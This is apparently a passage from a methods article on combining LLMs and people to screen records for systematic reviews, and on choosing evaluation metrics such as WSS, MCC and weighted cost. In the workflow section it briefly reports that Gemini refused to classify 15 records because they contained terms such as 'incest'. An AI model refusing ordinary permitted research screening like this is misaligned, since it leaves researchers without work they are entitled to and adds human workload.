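The "any" rule finds nine more relevant records but nearly doubles the number of irrelevant ones. A majority vote of three finds more relevant records and fewer irrelevant ones than a single screener. All these figures depend on the assumption that errors are independent.

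### Why shared errors shrink the gain

Screeners don't err independently, because some relevant records are harder to recognise than others. Suppose every screener keeps 80 of the 100 relevant records, and each has an even chance of keeping each of the other 20. Every screener still has 90% recall, but two of them will both miss 5 records on average, not the 1 that the formula gives. The "any" rule then has 95% recall instead of 99%. If all the screeners missed the same 10 records, adding more of them would never raise recall above 90%.

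In general, the share of relevant records that both screeners miss is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) plus the covariance of their misses, which is positive when they tend to miss the same records. Compared with independent misses, a positive covariance lowers recall under the "any" rule and raises it by the same amount under the "all" rule. Similarly, when both screeners tend to wrongly include the same records, the "any" rule passes fewer irrelevant records than it would if those errors were independent. The more errors two screeners share, the closer their combined results are to those of one screener.

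Recent models seem to share many errors. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) ran eight of them on a sample of records from 24 reviews. The models missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, yet they agreed closely, with a mean of 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Much of that agreement concerns irrelevant papers, so it doesn't by itself show that the models missed the same relevant ones. But a rough calculation suggests that they did share errors. If their errors were independent, models with these average error rates would disagree on about 19% of the records, whereas an AC1 of 0.83 corresponds to disagreement on about 13%.

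Research on other tasks supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to test questions and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if the models were accurate or related. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

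### Pairs of models on 23 Cochrane reviews

Sanghera and colleagues tested pairs on all 23 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. The six models they used, now rather old, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared prompts on a development set of 800 records, containing the reviews' 271 included records and 23 excluded records from each review. They then chose one prompt per model and ran every model except GPT-4 Turbo on all 119,695 search results.

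| Model | Recall, 800 records | Precision, 800 records | Recall, full search | Specificity, full search | Precision, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 45.8% | 100% | 41.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 81.8% | 90.4% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 | 87.1% | 57.8% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 81.9% | 92.5% | 82.3% | 98.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini | 76.0% | 87.3% | 75.6% | 97.6% | 6.8% |

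Three human researchers who screened the 800 records had recall of 72.0% to 77.5% and precision of about 90%. The models' precision fell on the full search because relevant records made up a third of the development set but only 0.2% of the search results.

Combining the models gave a wide range of operating points on the full search. "Work saved" here means the share of all records that the pair correctly excluded.

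| Pair | Rule | Recall | Precision | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet | Any | 100% | 0.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | Any | 95.2% | 0.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | Any | 93.7% | 3.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | All | 79.0% | 11.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemini and Claude Sonnet | All | 69.0% | 14.5% | 99.1% |

GPT-4o missed 26 of the 271 relevant records and Claude Sonnet missed 48, including 17 that both missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 5 of the same records, for a combined recall of 98.3%.

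Combining GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet was still worthwhile. Under the "any" rule, adding Claude Sonnet found 9 more relevant records but produced roughly 400 more false positives, or about 50 for each additional relevant record. Adding Llama 3 instead found 13 more, but with about 1,700 false positives for each. The best model to add is therefore one that keeps few irrelevant records, even if its recall is lower.

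Results vary between reviews as well. In a post hoc analysis, *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* applied the "any" rule to pairs of models on two clinical questions. One pair had 99% recall and 70% specificity, and the other had 94% recall and 76% specificity.

### How far to trust perfect recall

Sanghera and colleagues report in their abstract that 66 combinations had perfect recall on the development set, with a precision of up to 0.458, which fell to 0.145 on the full search. They also report that the combinations reduced the workload by 37.55% to 99.11%. No pair found every relevant record with 14.5% precision and removed 99% of the work, though a reader could easily conclude from the abstract that one did. Gemini and Claude Sonnet reached the precision of 0.145 under the "all" rule, but they missed 31% of the relevant records. The four pairs with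 perfect recall on the full search had a precision of at most 0.0039 and saved 37.55% to 41.81% of the work.

All four of those pairs included GPT-3.5, which had perfect recall on its own, so under the "any" rule a partner could only add false positives. The best precision with perfect recall on the development set was 0.458, the same as GPT-3.5 alone. The perfect scores therefore came from one model with one very lenient prompt, and combining models did not contribute to them.

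The full search didn't test that prompt on any new relevant records. Sanghera and colleagues explain in their preprint that the development set already contained all 271 included records. They chose this prompt for GPT-3.5 because it had missed none of them, then ran it on the same 271 mixed with far more irrelevant records. The full search is a fair test of specificity, but the unchanged recall mostly shows that the models gave similar answers when they screened the same relevant records again.

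If the team had fixed the prompt in advance, finding all 271 records would put the lower bound on recall at 98.9%. Even then, those records came from only 22 reviews, since one review included no studies. Missing nothing in 22 reviews is compatible with missing at least one study in up to 13% of new reviews. The team also removed 8,604 records without abstracts, which a real review would still have to screen.

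### Counting votes

With more than two models, the number of votes to include a record works as a score, and the number of votes required works as a threshold. *SciLitBench* tested this on its own review of literature-review automation, using configurations that each paired an open model with a particular prompt. For the rest of that review, it kept a record if at least 3 of the 5 best-performing configurations voted for it, or at least 4 of 10 configurations chosen for high recall.

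On the labelled records, this rule had 100% recall and 27.5% precision, and it reduced the workload by about 90%. Stricter vote requirements raised precision to 41.1% with at least 98% recall, and to 45.0% with at least 95% recall. The labelled set contained at most 52 relevant records, so the two stricter rules missed only one and two of them, respectively. That is very little evidence for choosing between the rules. The audit described in the previous section also suggested that even the most lenient rule missed about 8% of the relevant records in the rest of the search.

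### Sending disagreements to people

A team can also let the models decide only the records they agree on. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, propose the following workflow:

1. People independently screen 10% to 20% of the records and settle their disagreements.
2. The team refines a prompt on these records with one model until the model's decisions match theirs well enough.
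3. Two models from other companies screen the same records with the final prompt.
4. The team checks the records on which all three models agree. It abandons the method if F1 is below 0.9 or if Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, is below 0.8.
5. The models screen the remaining records. The team accepts their unanimous decisions, and people decide the rest.

The models miss a relevant record in step 5 only if all three exclude it. This protects recall much as the "any" rule does, while people remove many of the false positives that rule would let through.

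Hilkenmeier and colleagues used GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on a review with 2,514 records. Developing the prompt took 22 attempts. The models agreed on 402 of the 471 records that people had labelled, and wrongly excluded one of the 50 relevant records among them. They agreed on 1,647 of the other 2,043 records. The remaining 396 included 15 that Gemini refused to classify because they contained terms such as "incest". A research assistant screened those 396, the models' majority vote served as the second review, and an expert settled 120 disagreements.

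By the team's count, this took 1,458 human decisions, 71% fewer than the 5,028 needed for two people to screen everything. The team counted two decisions for each of the 471 labelled records, but three people had screened them. Counting all three gives 1,929 decisions, a reduction of 62%.

The team also compared full agreement with a majority vote across six datasets and found full agreement significantly better on every measure. This comparison is unfair to the majority vote. The two rules give the same decision whenever all three models agree. Full agreement scores higher because its calculation leaves out the records on which the models disagree, which are likely to be the hardest.

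The stopping rule is a weak safeguard for recall, as the results for the unanimous decisions show:

| Dataset | Records with full agreement | Recall on those records | F1 | Alpha | Passes the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown 2016 | 79% | 97% | 0.96 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Meijboom 2021 | 57% | 100% | 0.78 | 0.62 | No |
| Menon 2022 | 61% | 85% | 0.92 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Measles | 82% | 88% | 0.91 | 0.86 | Yes |
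| New review, labelled sample | 85% | 98% | 0.95 | 0.94 | Yes |
| New review, all records | 82% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 | Yes |

The rule would reject the only dataset in which the models lost no relevant records and accept the two in which they lost the most, because F1 and alpha penalise needless inclusions as well as misses. A team that wants to protect recall could instead limit how many labelled relevant records the models may unanimously exclude.

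### Running the same model twice

Running the same model again is a cheaper way to get a second opinion. The answers often change, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) had 12 older models rate 518 papers from two reviews five times each. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a perfect 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. They recommend running a model several times, accepting only unanimous decisions and giving the rest to people.

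Sending a decision to a person when the model changes its rating catches unstable decisions but not consistent mistakes. Llama 3.3 never changed its ratings, so none of its decisions would have gone to a person. Yet its accuracy on the larger review was 66.8%, slightly worse than the 67.6% that excluding every paper would achieve.

Figalová and colleagues repeated a screening run with a newer model, GPT-5.4, in their review of the social meaning of gaze. They screened the same 1,131 records on consecutive days, with the same prompt, files and record order. Recall was 82.6% in one run and 82.9% in the other, but the decisions differed on 94 records, 29 of which were eligible for the review. The first run kept 14 of these and the second kept the other 15, so two teams following identical procedures would have included different sets of studies.

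Both runs missed another 40 eligible records, whereas independent errors would have produced about 9 shared misses. Keeping every record that either run kept would therefore have raised recall to only 87.3%, instead of the 97% expected with independent errors.

Splitting the records into smaller files affected recall more than repeating the run did. GPT-5.4's recall was 82.6% when it received files of about 100 records but 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. For Gemini 3, the figures were 77.2% and 66.1%.

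Combining several models doesn't remove the variation between runs either. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, people had passed 26 records at the abstract stage, and three models under the "any" rule missed 1 of them in one trial and 4 in another. None of the missed records was among the 15 studies finally included.

### Pairing people with models

Figalová and colleagues also calculated what pairs of screeners would have found under the "any" rule. The review's lead read every record, while the four assistants split the records. The fourth column gives the number of shared misses expected if errors were independent.

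| Pair | Eligible records found (of 316) | Missed by both | Expected | Records kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and assistants | 310 (98.1%) | 6 | 10 | 647 (57.2%) |
| Lead and Gemini 3.1 | 310 (98.1%) | 6 | 9 | 762 (67.4%) |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 9 | 9 | 648 (57.3%) |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 (93.7%) | 20 | 10 | 648 (57.3%) |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 (93.4%) | 21 | 12–13 | 820 (72.5%) |
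| GPT-5.4, two runs | 276 (87.3%) | 40 | 9 | 548 (48.5%) |

The lead, the assistants and both GPT-5.4 runs found almost the same number of eligible records. However, GPT-5.4 missed largely different records from the lead, while it shared twice as many misses with the assistants as chance would predict. This difference cannot be seen from each screener's recall alone, so a team choosing a screener to pair with a model needs to compare their decisions record by record.

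A second run of GPT-5.4 was no more wasteful than a second human opinion. It kept 55 more records, 15 of them eligible, or a little under 4 for each eligible one. Adding the assistants to the lead meant keeping about the same number of extra records per eligible one, but it gained 48 eligible records.

These results probably make some of the pairs look better than they are, because the table leaves out any eligible record that the lead, the assistants, Gemini 3 and the first GPT-5.4 run all missed. The lead also judged every full text alone, which may have favoured records she had already kept. Both problems may partly explain why the lead and the assistants shared so few misses.

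Other evidence suggests that two people share relatively few errors. Sanghera and colleagues cite an estimate that one trained person finds 87% of relevant abstracts and two find 97%. If their errors were fully independent, two people would find 98.3%.

### Second reviewer, first filter or sole screener

When a model serves as a second reviewer, it and a person screen the same records, and either can keep a record. This corresponds to the "any" rule. When a model serves as a first filter, it screens every record, and people read only the abstracts it keeps. This corresponds to the "all" rule, since both the model and a person must keep a record. When a model is the sole screener, it alone decides which records go to full-text reading.

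The results from Figalová and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The row for the first filter is calculated from their pair results, on the assumption that the lead would have made the same decisions with fewer records to screen.

| Arrangement | Abstracts people read | Records sent to full text | Eligible records found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and assistants, either keeps | 2,262 | 647 | 98.1% |
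| Lead, with GPT-5.4 as second reviewer | 1,131 | 648 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 as first filter, then lead | 493 | 322 | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.4 as sole screener | 0 | 493 | 82.6% |

Using GPT-5.4 as the second reviewer halved people's abstract reading but lost three eligible records compared with two human screenings. The assistants spent 27 hours on their share of the work, while running the model took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. Adding the model can't lower the person's recall as long as either of them can keep a record without the other's agreement. If a third person settles disagreements instead, that person may reject some of the studies the model found. Sanghera and colleagues suggest that a model used as a second reviewer can trade some recall for fewer false positives.

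When a model filters records first, people can't recover what it excludes, and they add their own misses to the model's. If GPT-5.4 had screened first and the lead had then checked only the records it kept, together they would have found fewer eligible records than either alone. A model therefore needs a much lower threshold as a filter than as a second reviewer. If it kept 99% of the relevant records and two people then found 97% of those, the final recall would be about 96%.

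Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, used GPT-4o as a filter in a living review, one that researchers keep updating as new studies appear. The filter would have cut the initial screening of 11,939 records by 66%, and it cut screening for two updates by 79% and 86%. It didn't exclude any study that the review finally included, but the reported precision implies that each update had only one or two such studies. In the second update, it kept only 58% of the records that people had chosen for full-text reading.

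Adam and colleagues assume that screening makes up 20% of the work in a review, so even a perfect filter could save only about 13 weeks of a 67-week review.

When a model is the sole screener, people don't have to read any abstracts, but no one else can catch the relevant records it misses, and every false positive requires a full-text assessment. With a lenient prompt, GPT-3.5 kept about 69,000 irrelevant records from the Cochrane searches. As a filter before human screening, it would still have spared people from reading 50,000 abstracts. As the sole screener, it would have sent all 69,000 records to full-text assessment, which would take about 16,000 hours at the 14 minutes per record measured in the medical-teaching review.

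## Choosing metrics that reflect the cost of missed studies

A team that has tried several models, prompts, thresholds and combinations needs a way to compare them, and most evaluations use a single summary score. Every such score assigns a weight to missed studies relative to irrelevant abstracts kept for review, usually without stating it. One way to infer that weight is to find the threshold that maximises the score.

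The table does this for the running example of 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant. The first row is a program that excludes everything, and the other rows are the cut-offs between the five score bands used earlier. F2 gives more weight to recall than F1 does, and MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the last two columns, each missed study counts as 10 or 100 needless inclusions. The best value in each column is in bold.

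| Records kept | Relevant records found | Accuracy | F1 | F2 | MCC | Cost, 10 to 1 | Cost, 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **99.0%** | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 70 | 98.4% | **0.47** | **0.58** | **0.49** | **430** | 3,130 |
| 500 | 88 | 95.8% | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 532 | 1,612 |
| 1,085 | 95 | 90.1% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1,040 | **1,490** |
| 1,685 | 97 | 84.1% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1,618 | 1,888 |
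| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.02 | 0.05 | – | 9,900 | 9,900 |

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all records

The screener with 95% recall has an accuracy of (95 + 8,910) / 10,000, or about 90%. A program that excluded every record without reading it would have an accuracy of 99%, because only 100 of the 10,000 records are relevant. A missed study and a needless inclusion lower accuracy equally, so including more records raises accuracy only if more than half of the added records are relevant.

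Real models can also have high accuracy while missing relevant records. Madeyski and colleagues re-examined a 2025 benchmark by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues, which tested 18 LLMs on three biomedical reviews. In one review, gemma:7b found none of the 172 relevant records but had an accuracy of 96.2%, higher than that of two Llama models that found some. Kusa (2024) reports in *Automated Eligibility Screening and its Evaluation* that an average of 7.1% of records were relevant across 300 reviews, so excluding every record would give an average accuracy of about 93%. Even so, 17 of the 29 screening papers that Madeyski and colleagues surveyed reported accuracy.

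Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, avoids the worst of this problem. It is 92.5% for the screener with 95% recall and 50% for the program that excludes everything. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that balanced accuracy weights each error by the inverse of how common that kind of record is. With 1% of records relevant, a miss counts as much as 99 needless inclusions, and the cut-off with 95% recall scores best. With 10% relevant, a miss would count as much as only 9. The weight therefore depends on the proportion of relevant records in the search results, not on how serious the team considers a missed study.

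### F1 and F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Madeyski and colleagues explain that F1 comes from the evaluation of search engines, where nobody can count the true negatives. It improves on accuracy by giving a score of 0 to a screener that finds nothing, but it weights false positives and false negatives equally. In the example, F1 is 0.16 at 95% recall and 0.47 at 70% recall, so a team that maximised F1 would miss 30 of the 100 relevant records.

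F-beta lets the team put more weight on recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

*Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) describes F2 as more appropriate than F1 for screening because of the risk of excluding relevant studies. The Fβ formula gives each missed record β² times the weight of a false positive, so a miss counts as much as 4 false positives in F2 and 9 in F3, although F2 is usually described as treating recall as twice as important as precision.

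Neither F2 nor F3 weights recall heavily enough to favour the cut-off with 95% recall here. F2 is 0.32 at that cut-off but 0.58 at the one with 70% recall, and F3 is also higher at 70% recall, though only slightly. The cut-off with 95% recall doesn't score best until β reaches about 8.3, which means counting each missed study nearly 70 times as heavily as a false positive.

F-beta isn't quite a weighted cost, either. Ferrer rewrites it as

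1 − Fβ = (β²FN + FP) / (β² × relevant records + kept records)

F-beta equals one minus a fraction whose numerator is the weighted error total and whose denominator grows with the number of records kept, so two screeners with the same error total can score differently. Suppose one screener misses 30 relevant records and keeps 130 irrelevant ones, and another misses 10 and keeps 210. F2 weights each missed record four times as heavily as an irrelevant one kept, so both have an error total of 250, yet their F2 scores are 0.58 and 0.64. Ferrer considers it odd to reward a system for keeping more records, but in screening this favors the safer system, because when error totals are equal, the screener that keeps more records has also missed fewer relevant ones. Ferrer also warns against comparing F-beta across datasets with different prevalences, since the balance between the two errors changes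 with prevalence.

### Work saved over sampling

Work saved over sampling (WSS) fixes recall and measures the reading saved. It comes from the 2006 paper that tested a classifier on 15 drug reviews, *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification*. At 95% recall the formula is

WSS@95% = (TN + FN) / all records − 0.05

The first term is the share of records that nobody has to read. The 0.05 is subtracted because a team could discard 5% of the records at random and still keep 95% of the relevant ones on average. In the example, the screener excludes 8,915 of 10,000 records, so WSS is 0.8915 − 0.05, or about 0.84.

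A team can't use work saved over sampling (WSS) to choose a target recall, because the target is part of the metric's definition. WSS compares models at the same recall, and the one that leaves the least reading scores highest. Kusa counts almost 40 publications that have used it. *TiAb Review Plugin* reports WSS values from 46% to 89% for Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview on its five sepsis-related reviews.

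The measure can only be calculated in retrospect, because finding the point of 95% recall requires the correct label for every record, which a team in the middle of a review doesn't have. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) therefore describes it as a theoretical saving. A team that sets its threshold from a sample will usually end up somewhat above or below 95%, so its real saving will differ.

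WSS also needs a fine-grained ranking. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha calculated it by ranking the model's inclusions first, then its "maybe" records, then its exclusions. Suppose the screener in the example gave only yes-or-no answers and kept 500 records, 88 of them relevant. To find 95 relevant records, reviewers would have to find 7 of the 12 scattered among the 9,500 exclusions, which would mean reading about 5,100 more abstracts on average. WSS would drop from 0.84 to about 0.39. A low WSS may therefore be due largely to the answer format.

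WSS at 95% recall is also unstable, because it depends on where the last few relevant records needed to reach that recall are ranked. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) ran one classifier seven times on the same statin review with an identical command, and WSS on individual test portions varied by up to 0.144. With a different kind of model and different random starting values, it varied by up to 0.26. A difference of a few points between two models on one review is therefore little evidence that one is better.

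*Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) lists two further drawbacks of WSS. The metric ignores the difference in reading time between an abstract and a full text, and its maximum depends on the proportion of relevant records. A perfect ranking scores 0.94 in the running example but 0.475 if half the records are relevant.

Kusa removes the second problem by rescaling WSS so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. The constants cancel, leaving

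normalised WSS = TN / (TN + FP)

This is the specificity at the chosen recall, as Kusa, Lipani and colleagues reported in their journal article *An Analysis of Work Saved over Sampling*. For the screener with 95% recall, it is 90%.

To show that the choice of metric matters, Kusa averaged published results for seven models over the 15 drug reviews. Two models swapped fifth and sixth place between WSS and specificity. One averaged 0.3351 on WSS and 0.405 on specificity, and the other averaged 0.3348 and 0.409. These gaps prove little, because rerunning one model can change its score by much more. The argument for normalising doesn't depend on this example, since it rests on the algebra.

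Precision at a fixed recall has a similar fault, because its lowest possible value depends on prevalence. *Normalised Precision at Fixed Recall for Evaluating TAR* (Kusa, Peikos and colleagues, 2024) shows that rescaling it gives precision multiplied by specificity. The paper tests this normalised precision with 20 ranking methods on 100 reviews. Its correlation with the percentage of relevant records was 0.13, compared with 0.74 for plain precision and −0.57 for specificity. So specificity at 95% recall varies with prevalence in practice, even though prevalence isn't in its formula. Normalised precision is harder to use, however. It is 0.079 in the running example, and a team can't estimate its workload from that figure alone, while a specificity of 90% means the team can skip 8,910 irrelevant abstracts.

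Cohen, lead author of the 2006 paper, later replaced WSS with AUC, which covers the whole ranking instead of one point. Kusa argues against AUC by comparing two hypothetical models. One quickly finds over 60% of the relevant records but exceeds 80% only at the very end, while the other starts slowly but finds them all after going through 35% of the irrelevant ones. The first has the higher AUC, even though only the second would be useful for a review.

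### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC is the correlation between the screener's decisions and the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for random ones. It is undefined for a program that excludes or includes everything, because its formula then divides by zero. Some papers convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, on which random decisions score 0.5. Madeyski and colleagues found one paper that reported converted values of 0.64 to 0.77 for ChatGPT, which are only 0.28 to 0.53 on the usual scale.

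In the running example, MCC is 0.27 at 95% recall and 0.49 at 70%, so a team that maximised it would again lose 30 relevant records. Another way of writing the formula, adapted from Ferrer, shows why:

MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) × √(prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (share kept × (1 − share kept)))

The first part is better at 95% recall, 0.85 against 0.69. The second part is largest when the screener keeps very few records or nearly all of them. It falls from 0.71 to 0.32 as the share of records kept rises from 2% to 11%.

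Ferrer gives an example with 1,000 items, 100 of which should be detected. Applied to screening, a model that misses 10 relevant records and keeps no irrelevant ones has an MCC of 0.94, while a model that misses no relevant records and keeps 90 irrelevant ones has an MCC of 0.69. Most review teams would choose the second model because it loses no evidence, even though it adds about 21 hours of full-text work.

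Madeyski and colleagues call MCC unbiased and reasonably robust to imbalance, but others disagree. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) notes that MCC depends on prevalence, which makes datasets difficult to compare. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) proves that MCC is not robust to class imbalance and adds a constant to the formula to reduce the effect. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traces the claim that researchers generally regard MCC as a "balanced measure" to a 2007 Wikipedia edit with no evidence behind it.

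### Total weighted cost

The most direct approach is to state the cost ratio, k, and add up the errors:

cost = k × FN + FP

This applies the cost rule for individual records to a whole search. With k = 10, the cut-off with 95% recall has a total of 10 × 5 + 990 = 1,040, and the cut-off with 70% recall has the lowest total, 430. With k = 100, the 95% cut-off has the lowest total.

Ferrer recommends dividing a screener's cost by the cost of the better of two trivial screeners, one that excludes everything and one that includes everything. A result above 1 means that the team would do better with the trivial screener. At k = 10, excluding everything has a cost of 1,000, so the screener with 95% recall scores 1.04. This is not a reason to exclude every study, because a 95% recall target implies a cost ratio of at least 83 here, as the score bands showed, and 10 is too low for a team with that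 target.

Medical researchers may know this calculation as net benefit, which in this notation is (TP − FP / k) / all records. For a given search, net benefit and total cost rank screeners in the same order.

Like the cost rule, total cost counts every missed study equally. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023) makes this criticism of all measures that treat records only as relevant or irrelevant. It proposes judging a screener by how much the studies it misses would change the review's results.

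### A weighted MCC

Madeyski and colleagues wanted a measure that keeps MCC's comparison with chance but penalises missed studies more. Their weighted MCC counts every relevant record w times by multiplying the true positives and false negatives by w before applying the ordinary formula. Their default is w = 10.

They illustrate it with two Llama models from the Delgado-Chaves benchmark:

| | Llama3-Athene 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
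|---|---|---|
| Relevant records found (of 172) | 47 | 82 |
| Relevant records missed | 125 | 90 |
| Irrelevant records kept | 82 | 281 |
| Irrelevant records excluded | 4,242 | 4,048 |
| MCC | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Weighted MCC, w = 10 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Cost, 10 to 1 | 1,332 | 1,181 |

For the 70B model, the 47 true positives become 470 and the 125 false negatives become 1,250:

(470 × 4,242 − 82 × 1,250) / √(552 × 1,720 × 4,324 × 5,492) = 0.40

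For the 8B model, they become 820 and 900:

(820 × 4,048 − 281 × 900) / √(1,101 × 1,720 × 4,329 × 4,948) = 0.48

The weighting breaks the tie in favour of the smaller model, which found 35 more relevant records but produced 199 more false positives, or about 6 for each additional relevant record. The smaller model also has the lower total cost. Neither model is fit for use, since even the better one misses 52% of the relevant records.

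### Three different winners on 9,695 records

The most striking case is a review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant. It comes from their reanalysis of *SESR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark built from 24 published software-engineering reviews. The cost column in the table below is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | Lost evidence | MCC | Weighted MCC | Cost, 10 to 1 |
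|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | **94.4%** | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% | **0.48** | 0.60 | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.40 | **0.72** | **2,043** |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 7,698 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 9,180 | 5.3% | **0%** | – | – | 9,180 |

The model with the highest accuracy missed nearly two-thirds of the relevant studies. Excluding all 9,695 records would have been 94.7% accurate, higher than any of the models. The model with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) missed 43.9% of the relevant studies, while the one with the highest weighted MCC missed 5.8%.

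Maximising recall alone ignores the time reviewers spend on irrelevant records. Ministral had perfect recall because it included every record, so it saved no work. GPT-4.1 nano found 20 more relevant records than GPT-4o but kept 5,855 more irrelevant ones, or 293 for each extra relevant record. At 14 minutes per full text, finding those 20 records would take about 1,370 hours of extra reading.

MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where a comparison was possible, and weighted MCC always ranked the one with higher recall first. The two metrics differed less in the biomedical benchmark, where they ranked 31 of 384 pairs of models (8%) in opposite orders.

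### Is w a price?

Madeyski and colleagues admit that they have no independent rationale for w = 10. They recommend consulting the review's users and, in benchmark studies, reporting results for several weights. Their argument for 10 as a default, described earlier, rests on the 12 reviews where the choice of model changed, always at a weight below 7.

The 12 reviews support that argument less than they seem to, because they were selected by comparing the winning model at w = 1 with the winner at w = 10. The change of winner therefore had to fall between 1 and 10, and the reviews don't show whether another model would win at w = 50. The models also differed greatly in recall, which makes choosing between them easier than choosing a threshold for one model. In the running example, weighted MCC at w = 10 is almost the same for the cut-offs with 70% and 88% recall (0.748 and 0.749), and the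 95% cut-off doesn't score best until w is about 80.

A second problem with weighting is that it has the same effect as changing the prevalence. If each of 100 relevant records is counted 10 times, the screener gets the score it would get in a search with 1,000 relevant records and 9,900 irrelevant ones. For the screener with 95% recall, MCC rises from 0.27 to 0.64, although its decisions are the same.

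This makes the weighted value hard to interpret. Madeyski and colleagues expect it to be lower than plain MCC, because it penalizes misses, and treat a higher value as a sign of unusually high recall. But in their own tables, Claude's score rose from 0.39 on plain MCC to 0.47 on the weighted version, although it missed 63.3% of the relevant records. Weighting lowered the scores in two smaller reviews where a third to a half of the records were relevant, so prevalence seems to explain the direction of the change better than recall does. Madeyski and colleagues advise reporting plain MCC alongside the weighted value, and using plain MCC to combine results across reviews.

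Behaving like a change of prevalence isn't a fault in itself. Ferrer shows that the cost ratio and the prevalence also merge into one number in the normalised cost. The trouble is that MCC doesn't respond to that number as a cost would, and one of Madeyski and colleagues' own examples shows this. The example is the smaller of the two software-engineering reviews that ChatGPT-4 screened:

| Threshold | Relevant records missed (of 64) | Irrelevant records kept (of 70) | Cost, 10 to 1 | Weighted MCC |
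|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or higher | 14 | 35 | 175 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 177 | 0.330 |

Total cost is slightly lower at the first threshold, but weighted MCC is much higher at the second, which misses two more studies. Madeyski and colleagues defend this result. They say their metric, unlike the simple cost, also credits the stricter threshold for correctly excluding 18 more irrelevant records, and that such a large saving can make up for a small loss of evidence.

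The choice is defensible because the two costs are almost equal, but the explanation counts 18 records twice, since the cost already includes those correct exclusions as a drop in false positives. More seriously, weighted MCC favours the higher threshold at every value of w, because w has no effect on recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.28 at the lower threshold and 0.51 at the higher. Total cost favours the lower threshold whenever a missed study counts for more than 9 needless inclusions.

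Weighted MCC also disagrees with a weighted error count on the 9,695 records. A team that considers one missed study as bad as 300 needless inclusions should choose GPT-4.1 nano over GPT-4o, but weighted MCC ranks GPT-4o first at every weight. In other comparisons, weighted MCC favours the model with higher recall at a lower weight than the error count does. For example, it ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4.1 mini from a weight of about 3.3, while the error count does so only from 7.2. A weight of 10 in weighted MCC therefore doesn't mean that a missed study is 10 times as bad as a needless inclusion.

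Madeyski and colleagues' best defence of weighted MCC is that nobody should use it alone. For a live review, they advise setting a limit on lost evidence in advance, rejecting any screener that exceeds that limit or does no better than chance, and only then ranking the rest by weighted MCC. The limit provides most of the protection. A team could just as well rank the remaining screeners by their number of false positives, a count that needs no weight and translates directly into hours of reading.

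### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much of the evidence does the screener lose? | Recall or lost evidence, with a confidence interval if it comes from a sample |
| Which model saves the most reading at the recall we need? | Specificity at that recall, or the number of records left to read |
| How does a new ranking method compare with older ones on the same review? | WSS at 95% recall, over repeated runs |
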